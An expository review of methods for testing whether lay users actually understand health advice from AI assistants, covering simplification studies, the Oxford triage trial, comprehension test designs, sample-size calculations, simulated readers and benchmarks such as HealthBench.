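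Simplifying a text can leave people feeling only slightly better informed. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of treatment software for insomnia and smoking on 1,000 people in South Korea who had sleep problems or smoked. GPT-4o's versions raised perceived understanding of the insomnia software from 1.29 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the manufacturer's text raised it from 1.34 to 1.38. The results for the smoking software were similar. Even after reading the simplified text, people rated their understanding below the scale's midpoint of 2 on average. The simplified versions also had clearer paragraphs and highlighted key points, so we can't credit the improvement to the wording alone.

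### AI summaries against human ones

It is harder for AI to improve on text that a person wrote for the public than on a scan report written for other doctors. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and Leroy, 2025) compared AI summaries with ones people had written for the public. According to *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), people rated the two kinds similarly but understood the human-written ones better. If so, a developer who had only asked for ratings would have concluded that the AI summaries were just as good.

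Chan and colleagues then tested whether AI summaries do better when they are tailored to what each reader wants. Fifty people without medical training each read three expert-written summaries of medical research. For three other pieces of research, they first asked a chatbot at least three questions, and GPT-5.2 used the conversation to write them a personal summary. Average comprehension scores were 9.03 for the expert summaries and 9.83 for the personal ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the personal summaries and 13 did worse.

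This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 writes better than the experts. People could have learned from the conversation, and they always read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped them with the personal summaries.

People in the study rated the personal summaries higher on all nine qualities, including simplicity and how well the summary matched their knowledge. But the ratings were almost unrelated to comprehension scores, with no correlation above 0.08. Fifty people are too few to rule out a modest correlation of around 0.3, but the study would almost certainly have detected a strong one.

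Chan and colleagues also compared five models, without testing readers on the results. They measured how closely each model's summaries matched the reading level of health websites that each person used, averaged over four formulas including Flesch-Kincaid, and how many of that person's questions the summaries answered. When the models had a profile of the reader, Qwen3, a small open model, came closer to the reading level than GPT-5.2, missing it by 2.0 grades rather than 3.6. But Qwen3's summaries covered 40 percent of people's questions, compared with 56 percent for GPT-5.2's.

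*Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study by Etkin and colleagues in which people with strong comprehension skills understood AI-generated summaries less accurately than the original text. Etkin and colleagues think this may be because the summaries often leave out important details.

### Why a clear explanation can mislead

People overrated their understanding long before chatbots existed. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as bicycles and zippers. People were fairly confident until they had to explain in detail how the things worked, and then their confidence fell sharply.

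A clear explanation can leave people believing they have understood it when they haven't. Researchers who study teaching call this an "illusion of understanding." *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Kulgemeyer and Wittwer in which learners received common misconceptions presented as correct science and could still come away feeling that they understood the subject well.

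The problem also appears when people read explanations of AI systems. According to *Irresponsible Counselors*, Chromik and colleagues gave people understandable explanations of how an AI model reached its decisions. People felt they understood the model but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to show how an AI system works, with and without an AI-written explanation. The explanations raised perceived understanding and perceived trust. Higher trust is good if the explanation is correct, but it makes people less likely to question an incorrect one.

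*Irresponsible Counselors* argues that chatbots make the illusion of understanding more likely because they write fluently, sound confident and turn a messy problem into an orderly story. People may then feel that the matter is settled and not check it with anyone else. This argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result. To test it, researchers would need to compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same answer, and measure how well people think they understood and how well they actually did.

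Readers who feel they understand a text are sometimes right. Sunshine and colleagues' volunteers underestimated how well they understood the original reports, so some of their new confidence was justified. Easier text could also keep a patient from giving up on a report, even if it adds little to a test score. False confidence is most dangerous when the answer seems complete and nothing prompts the reader to check it. Rozenblit and Keil's participants found out how little they knew only because someone asked them to explain it, which rarely happens to a patient reading a chatbot's answer at home.

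## How to test whether an assistant's users understand its answers

In the trials at Google and in Mainz, people read a finished text and then answered questions about it. A patient using an assistant at home has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to ask and which details to mention, and make sense of the answer. She may ask a follow-up question, and then she does something, such as calling an ambulance or going to bed.

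That last step is often why people ask. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise people how urgently they need care, cites a poll in which 32 percent of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of the people who use AI this way, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests skip the start of the consultation. They use tidy case descriptions, so the model never has to deal with a user who doesn't know which symptoms matter.

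### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the process from the user's first question to their decision. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best action for each. The options were self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what to mention.

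The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the health service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47 percent of the control group did.

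The conversations show where the chatbot users lost ground.

| Who named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person, at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the second row is about 26 points lower than the first, partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the person never added more.

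At least another 34 points are lost between the model's suggestions and the person's final answer, and this loss has more to do with understanding. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of them were relevant. Of the conditions that people then listed, 38.7 percent were relevant, so people picked from the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

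A readability formula could not have detected either problem. Two people sent one of the models very similar messages describing a bleed around the brain. It advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care. "Lie down in a dark room" has 6 words and 6 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is

0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × (6 ÷ 6) − 15.59 = −1.45

"Seek emergency care" has 3 words and 6 syllables:

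0.39 × 3 + 11.8 × (6 ÷ 3) − 15.59 = 9.18

The dangerous advice scores more than ten grades easier.

Somebody who read that advice and stayed in bed would have understood it, but the trial would count this as a wrong action. That is sensible in a safety test, but it means the 44 percent doesn't measure comprehension. To measure comprehension, researchers also have to record what the assistant advised and compare it with what the person decided.

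The participants were paid £2.25 each to read about a sick person and were not ill themselves. The models date from 2024 and are several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit. They also tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario, which gives some reason to doubt that better benchmark scores will help users.

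### What has followed

*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-Large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a Veeva registry entry, describes a larger trial in which people read one of 48 short cases, guess the cause and choose how soon to seek care. They then look the problem up with either DeepSeek or a search engine and answer again. Comparing each person's two answers shows what the tool added, which Bean and colleagues could only infer from differences between groups. The sponsor, Huazhong University of Science and Technology, lists the trial as completed in July 2025 with 6,360 participants.

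*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a newer product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, on 60 written cases, without users. More than half of the time, ChatGPT Health told patients with an emergency to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

OpenAI replied that people don't use ChatGPT Health to get a single response to a written case, and that it designed the product for people who ask follow-up questions and add context (Advisory Board, 2026). This is a fair objection to the study, but also a good reason to test with real people. Bean and colleagues' participants could send as many messages as they liked and still did no better than the control group.

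### Choosing a test

There are six main ways to find out what someone has taken from an answer.

| Test | What it captures | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Recognizing a fact or a simple inference | Low, because software scores it | People guess, already know the answer, or match words in the text to words in the options |
| Cloze test | Predicting missing words from the context | Very low, because software also makes the test | People complete familiar phrases they don't understand |
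| Stating the main point | Finding what matters most | Medium, because somebody has to score the answers | Paid participants write too little or copy the first sentence |
| Teach-back | Explaining the information in one's own words | High, because each reader needs a trained listener | The listener gives hints, or a reader who understood explains badly |
| Choosing an action | Turning the answer into a decision | Low to score, but experts must agree on the right action | People already know what to do, or say one thing and do another |
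| Delayed recall | What remains when the reader needs it | High, because researchers must reach people again | Careless readers drop out, and others look the answer up in the meantime |

The best test depends on how people will use the answer. For advice about symptoms, the best single test is probably to ask users to choose an action. *CARE-Bench* describes replies to vague symptoms that mix self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, leaving the user without a clear next step. Someone could correctly answer a multiple-choice question about every sentence in such a reply and still not know whether to go to the hospital.

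Delayed recall is more relevant for instructions that someone will follow next week. The wound care cartoons mentioned earlier showed their large advantage three days after patients received them, about when a patient might be changing a dressing alone.

Teach-back is the method closest to what a good nurse does. The reader explains the answer as if to a relative, and the listener checks the explanation against a list of points the reader needs to know, marking each as right, missing or wrong. In a clinic, the nurse then explains again whatever the patient missed. In a test, researchers should score the first attempt, because later attempts also reflect the extra explanation. Teach-back is also good at exposing false confidence, because it makes people explain things, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did.

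Guessing and prior knowledge are easier to deal with. *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measured what people learned from science news by asking the same six questions before and after reading, with "I do not know" as an option. Someone who gets two questions right beforehand and five afterwards has gained three out of a possible four. The researchers count "I do not know" as wrong but record it separately, so they can distinguish a reader who learned nothing from one who came away with a false belief.

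In one study, 30 science and engineering students averaged 80 percent after reading a professional news article, 75 percent after reading the paper's abstract and 49 percent after reading a social media post about it. These scores may be a little high, because the students had seen the questions before they read and knew what to look for. Researchers can avoid this by putting the questions to a separate group that has read nothing.

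Careless participants are harder to deal with. In a pilot study, Guidroz and colleagues asked people to write their answers, and many wrote too little to show whether they had understood. The researchers suspected that people on survey platforms have a reason to rush, so they used multiple choice in the main trial and excluded anyone who gave a nonsensical answer to a simple attention check. Written answers can work if they are short. Bean and colleagues asked people only to name medical conditions, and software matched the names to the doctors' list, allowing for misspellings. The software agreed with hand scoring on 196 of 200 answers.

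Longer answers, and teach-back in particular, probably need a live conversation and people who have a reason to care.

Finally, a reader who can see the text may answer a question by finding a matching phrase, without understanding the text. Hiding the text prevents this, but it is unrealistic if the reader can scroll back through the chat. A question that requires an inference solves the problem with the text still visible, because no sentence in the text contains the answer.

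### One question from start to finish

Perplexity gave a misleading "no" when asked whether a mother should stop breastfeeding before her child's anesthesia, and the same question can show how a good test would work.

The test should begin with questions real people have asked, including their spelling mistakes. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used real ChatGPT health conversations from four countries in the Global South and what the users reported about themselves, because advice that is harmless for one person can be dangerous for another. In this case, the baby's age and the time of the operation could matter. Some participants should also read a short scenario, write the question themselves, and follow up as they would at home. That would show how often people leave out those details and whether the assistant asks for them.

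Next, the researchers have to decide whose understanding they care about and recruit those people. In this case they need parents of babies, including parents who read poorly. They may have to recruit the poor readers in clinics or adult literacy classes instead of online. The researchers should also read the test questions aloud to anyone who wants help. Otherwise a parent may fail because of the test's wording and not the assistant's. They should report results for weaker readers separately. In Duffy and U'Ren's study, simpler vocabulary helped weaker readers but did almost nothing for stronger ones, so an overall average would have hidden much of the benefit.

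The test also needs a comparison group. If 70 percent of parents answer a question correctly, that could mean the assistant's answer is good or that the question is easy. To tell which, a tester could randomly assign parents to read either the assistant's answer or the hospital's own leaflet, then ask both groups the same question. A developer might instead compare the new model's answer with the old one's.

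The people who write the test questions should work from medical guidance and never see the AI text. Otherwise they will tend to ask about whatever the text covers, in the same words. For example, they could ask "The anesthetic is at 9 am. When must the last breastfeed end?" and "Your baby wakes up hungry at 7 am. What do you do?"

Clinicians should separately check whether the assistant's answer is correct and complete. Suppose a parent says she would feed the baby at 7, when the baby should be fasting. If the answer gave the right fasting time, she misunderstood it. If it left the time out or got it wrong, she may have understood everything it said. Both cases are dangerous, but the developer needs to make the explanation clearer in the first and fix the facts in the second.

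Each parent should also say how sure she is of each answer. The users of two assistants might both get 75 percent right. With one assistant, most of the parents who are wrong feel unsure and will probably phone the ward. With the other, most of them feel certain and will feed the baby. The two assistants would get the same ordinary test score, so researchers should also report how many readers were both wrong and confident.

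### How many readers a test needs

The number of readers depends mainly on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. By convention, a test should have at most a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80 percent chance of finding a real one. If each person answers one question, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers in the two groups, then

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

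The 7.85 comes from the two conventional percentages. Google's open-book result was 44.3 percent correct for the original passages and 48.2 percent for the simplified ones:

7.85 × (0.443 × 0.557 + 0.482 × 0.518) ÷ 0.039² ≈ 2,560

In Mainz the scores were 62.2 and 82.2 percent:

7.85 × (0.622 × 0.378 + 0.822 × 0.178) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 75

A difference five times as large needs about one thirty-fourth as many people, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

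Asking each person several questions reduces these numbers, but ten answers from one person are worth less than ten answers from ten people. Someone who reads well or tries hard will tend to get most of the questions right. If r is the correlation between one person's answers and m is the number of questions each person gets, then

people needed = people needed with one question × [1 + (m − 1) × r] ÷ m

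Google's trial gives a rough idea of r. Its 4,563 participants gave 49,582 answers, or about 11 each. If the six groups were of equal size, the published confidence interval is about one and a half times as wide as it would be if every answer were independent, which implies that r is about 0.14. With ten questions per person, the 2,560 becomes

2,560 × (1 + 9 × 0.14) ÷ 10 ≈ 580

With twenty questions it is about 470, and adding more questions would never bring it below about 360. Readers also get tired, so there is little reason to ask many more than ten.

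More readers can't make up for testing too few answers. In Mainz, testing a thousand more patients would have measured the gains for the five documents more precisely, but would have provided little evidence about the next document that ChatGPT simplified. An assistant answers questions on every subject, so it is better to test many answers with fewer readers for each. If each group had 580 people and each person answered ten questions, a developer could test 100 answers and still collect 58 responses to each one from each group.

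The questions should also be of middling difficulty, unlike those about the gaze-guided stories, which were too easy to show any improvement.

### Simulated readers

Language models can also simulate readers, which costs far less than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o act as a patient with no medical knowledge and consult each of the three models ten times about each scenario.

The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, choosing the right action 57.3 percent of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. Their results also varied too little within each combination of model and scenario. For choosing an action, 26 of the 30 combinations had either ten successes out of ten or none. The simulations weren't much use for finding the difficult scenarios either. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another,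 real people did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing an action, and no better at naming a condition.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, ran a similar check on reading comprehension with far more data. They had 71,789 answers to questions about short texts from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, and about 69 percent of the answers were right. GPT-5.4, told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes, got 97 percent right.

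The researchers then limited the models' memory. In one version, the model read the text, wrote down at most four facts, and answered from those facts alone. In the other, it saw the question first and picked out at most two facts that seemed relevant. The researchers compared the models' results with those of half the pupils, and used the other half to show how closely real children match one another.

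| Reader | Distance from the pupils' average score | Correlation with the pupils on which questions were hard |
|---|---|---|
| The other half of the pupils | 2.6 points | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, acting as a pupil | 28.7 points | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, four facts | 12.9 points | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, acting as a pupil | 28.5 points | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, four facts | 3.1 points | 0.30 |
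| Llama 3.3, two facts | 23.8 points | 0.46 |

With four facts, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came almost as close to the pupils' average as other real pupils did. But it was worse than random guessing at predicting which questions the pupils would find hard. Guessing does fairly well on this measure because it gets true-or-false questions right more often than questions with several boxes to tick, which the pupils also found hardest. Llama 3.3 with two facts had the highest correlation of any simulated reader, but it barely beat guessing.

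A simulated reader can have the right average score for the wrong reasons. Balog and Bakken found that keeping random facts worked about as well as keeping the most important ones, and they don't claim that their method reproduces how a child reads. A developer mostly wants to know which answers people will misunderstand, and the simulations were weakest at predicting that.

Soós and colleagues had the same problem when they simulated adult readers. Their simulated reader also answers from a short memory of the text, can answer "I do not know", and gives a probability for each option instead of a single choice. After tuning, its overall mix of right, wrong and "I do not know" answers closely matched that of real readers. But the learning gains it predicted correlated with real readers' gains at only about 0.26.

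One study used a simulated reader to select articles for training a news-writing model, then tested the trained model's articles on people. Readers made 77.7 percent of their possible gain in correct answers, compared with 71.9 percent for a strong rival system. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.048), and the raw gain was almost the same for both systems (45.7 and 44.6 points). This is modest evidence that a simulated reader can help filter drafts.

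*KnowledgeGain* also compares an AI judge's ratings with how much people learned, which the studies of AI judges did not do. The judge rated the articles for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. None of the automatic measures that Soós and colleagues tested, including the judge's ratings, had a rank correlation above 0.30 with learning.

More capable models may make worse simulated readers. The eye-tracking research has shown that larger models tend to predict reading times less well. Oh and Linzen (2025) attribute this to the models' enormous training data and superior memory in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*.

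One approach is to use a weak model as the reader. Jiang, Shi and Luo (2025), in *JRE-L*, first asked a model how readable an article was, but the model rated a jargon-filled version about the same as a plain one, probably because it understood both. They then had one model write a popular science article and a much smaller one read it and take notes explaining the key terms. A third model looked for mistakes in the notes and suggested changes to the article. If the small model couldn't explain "blockchain", for example, the article probably hadn't explained it well enough.

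Using a small language model as a test reader is a clever way to find unexplained terms, but it doesn't show that people understand the result. Jiang and colleagues evaluated the articles with readability formulas and four human raters, who all had or were studying for a master's degree, but they didn't test anyone's comprehension. Replacing the small model with a larger one barely changed the formula scores, so the small model's weakness may not have mattered.

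Some researchers check simulated participants less carefully. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate them, describes one study in which researchers judged by eye whether simulated survey answers followed the trends in public emotion during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Where cheap measures fit

A developer can use a readability formula as a first check for when somebody should read a sample of a new version's answers. A good score doesn't mean users will understand them, though. "Your nodes are positive" would score as easy to read, but a patient could mistake it for good news when it means that cancer has spread to the lymph nodes.

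An AI judge or a simulated reader can do more, provided that the developer has compared its ratings with real readers' results on the same kind of answer. For example, the developer could check whether the judge gives better ratings to the answers people understood, using 50 answers that people have already been tested on. With 50 answers, a correlation below about 0.28 could easily be due to chance. A judge that passes this check can sort thousands of new answers, and the developer can then test readers on the ones it rates worst and on a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal confusing answers that the judge rated well. The developer should repeat the check whenever the judge or the assistant changes.

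### What current benchmarks check

The best-known benchmark for health chatbots is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations. In each one, the model must give the best possible response to the user's last message (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). Doctors wrote separate grading criteria for each conversation, such as including a necessary fact or avoiding technical jargon.

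Communication is a substantial part of HealthBench's grading. National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists "expertise-tailored communication" among the benchmark's seven themes. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists communication quality among the five categories in which every response is rated.

HealthBench gives every conversation its own criteria, which are in effect a plain-language checklist. These are much better than a readability formula because a doctor can require an answer to explain "positive nodes" to a layperson.

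But HealthBench doesn't test whether anyone understands the answers, because no user reads the final response and decides what to do. GPT-4.1 grades each response against the criteria, and OpenAI validated it by showing that it agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with one another. Most of these answers aren't meant for doctors, though, and Krenn and colleagues doubt that experts can predict what lay people will understand. The conversations were generated synthetically or came from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

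OpenAI's later HealthBench Professional uses clinicians' real conversations, so it is a better test of help for doctors, who already know the vocabulary, than of whether lay users understand the answers. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians reviewed every example.

Researchers are still building new evaluations around simulated patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) is a framework for testing tools that tell patients how urgently they need care. It uses GPT-5.2 both to play the patient and to judge the result, on the same scorecard that human raters use. The scores reflect what raters think of the advice, so they would still need to be checked against what patients do with it.

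### Is testing on people too slow?

Developers update their assistants too often to wait sixteen months for each test result. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data for their trial in October 2024 and published the results in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced all three they tested.

Testing people took less than half of that time. The researchers collected all 2,400 responses in under eight weeks and paid the 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. Writing the scenarios and getting seven doctors to set the right answers must have taken much more work, but a developer needs to do that only once, because test questions based on medical guidance instead of the AI's text will work just as well on the next version.

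Checking an update also takes fewer people than measuring a small benefit. Suppose readers get 75 percent of the questions right with the current version, and the developer wants to detect a drop to 65 percent with the new one. That takes about 330 people per group if each answers one question, or about 75 if each answers ten, assuming the same correlation as before. An online panel could probably provide that many in a few days, though parents who read poorly would take longer to find.

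A product's own records can provide some evidence of understanding. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyzed 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free public symptom checker, over 28 weeks in 2025. The site recorded its advice and what users said they intended to do next. A large gap between the two would suggest that users don't understand the advice or don't believe it.

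Those users chose between an older questionnaire and a newer chatbot, so differences between the two groups may come from differences in who prefers a chatbot. A developer could avoid this by randomly assigning each user to one of two versions. People who give up halfway would still be missing from the results, and they may be the ones who understood least.

The amount of testing should also depend on what could go wrong. John Mafi, a primary care physician at UCLA Health quoted by Advisory Board, wants a controlled trial before anyone releases a chatbot to make "life-affecting decisions". That seems right for a new product that tells people whether to go to the hospital, but it would be excessive for a minor update or an assistant that explains why leaves change color.

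A test with 75 people per group would usually miss a drop of three or four points, so several such drops in a row could add up to a serious decline without any single update failing. To catch that, a developer can test every new version against one fixed old version as well as the one before it.
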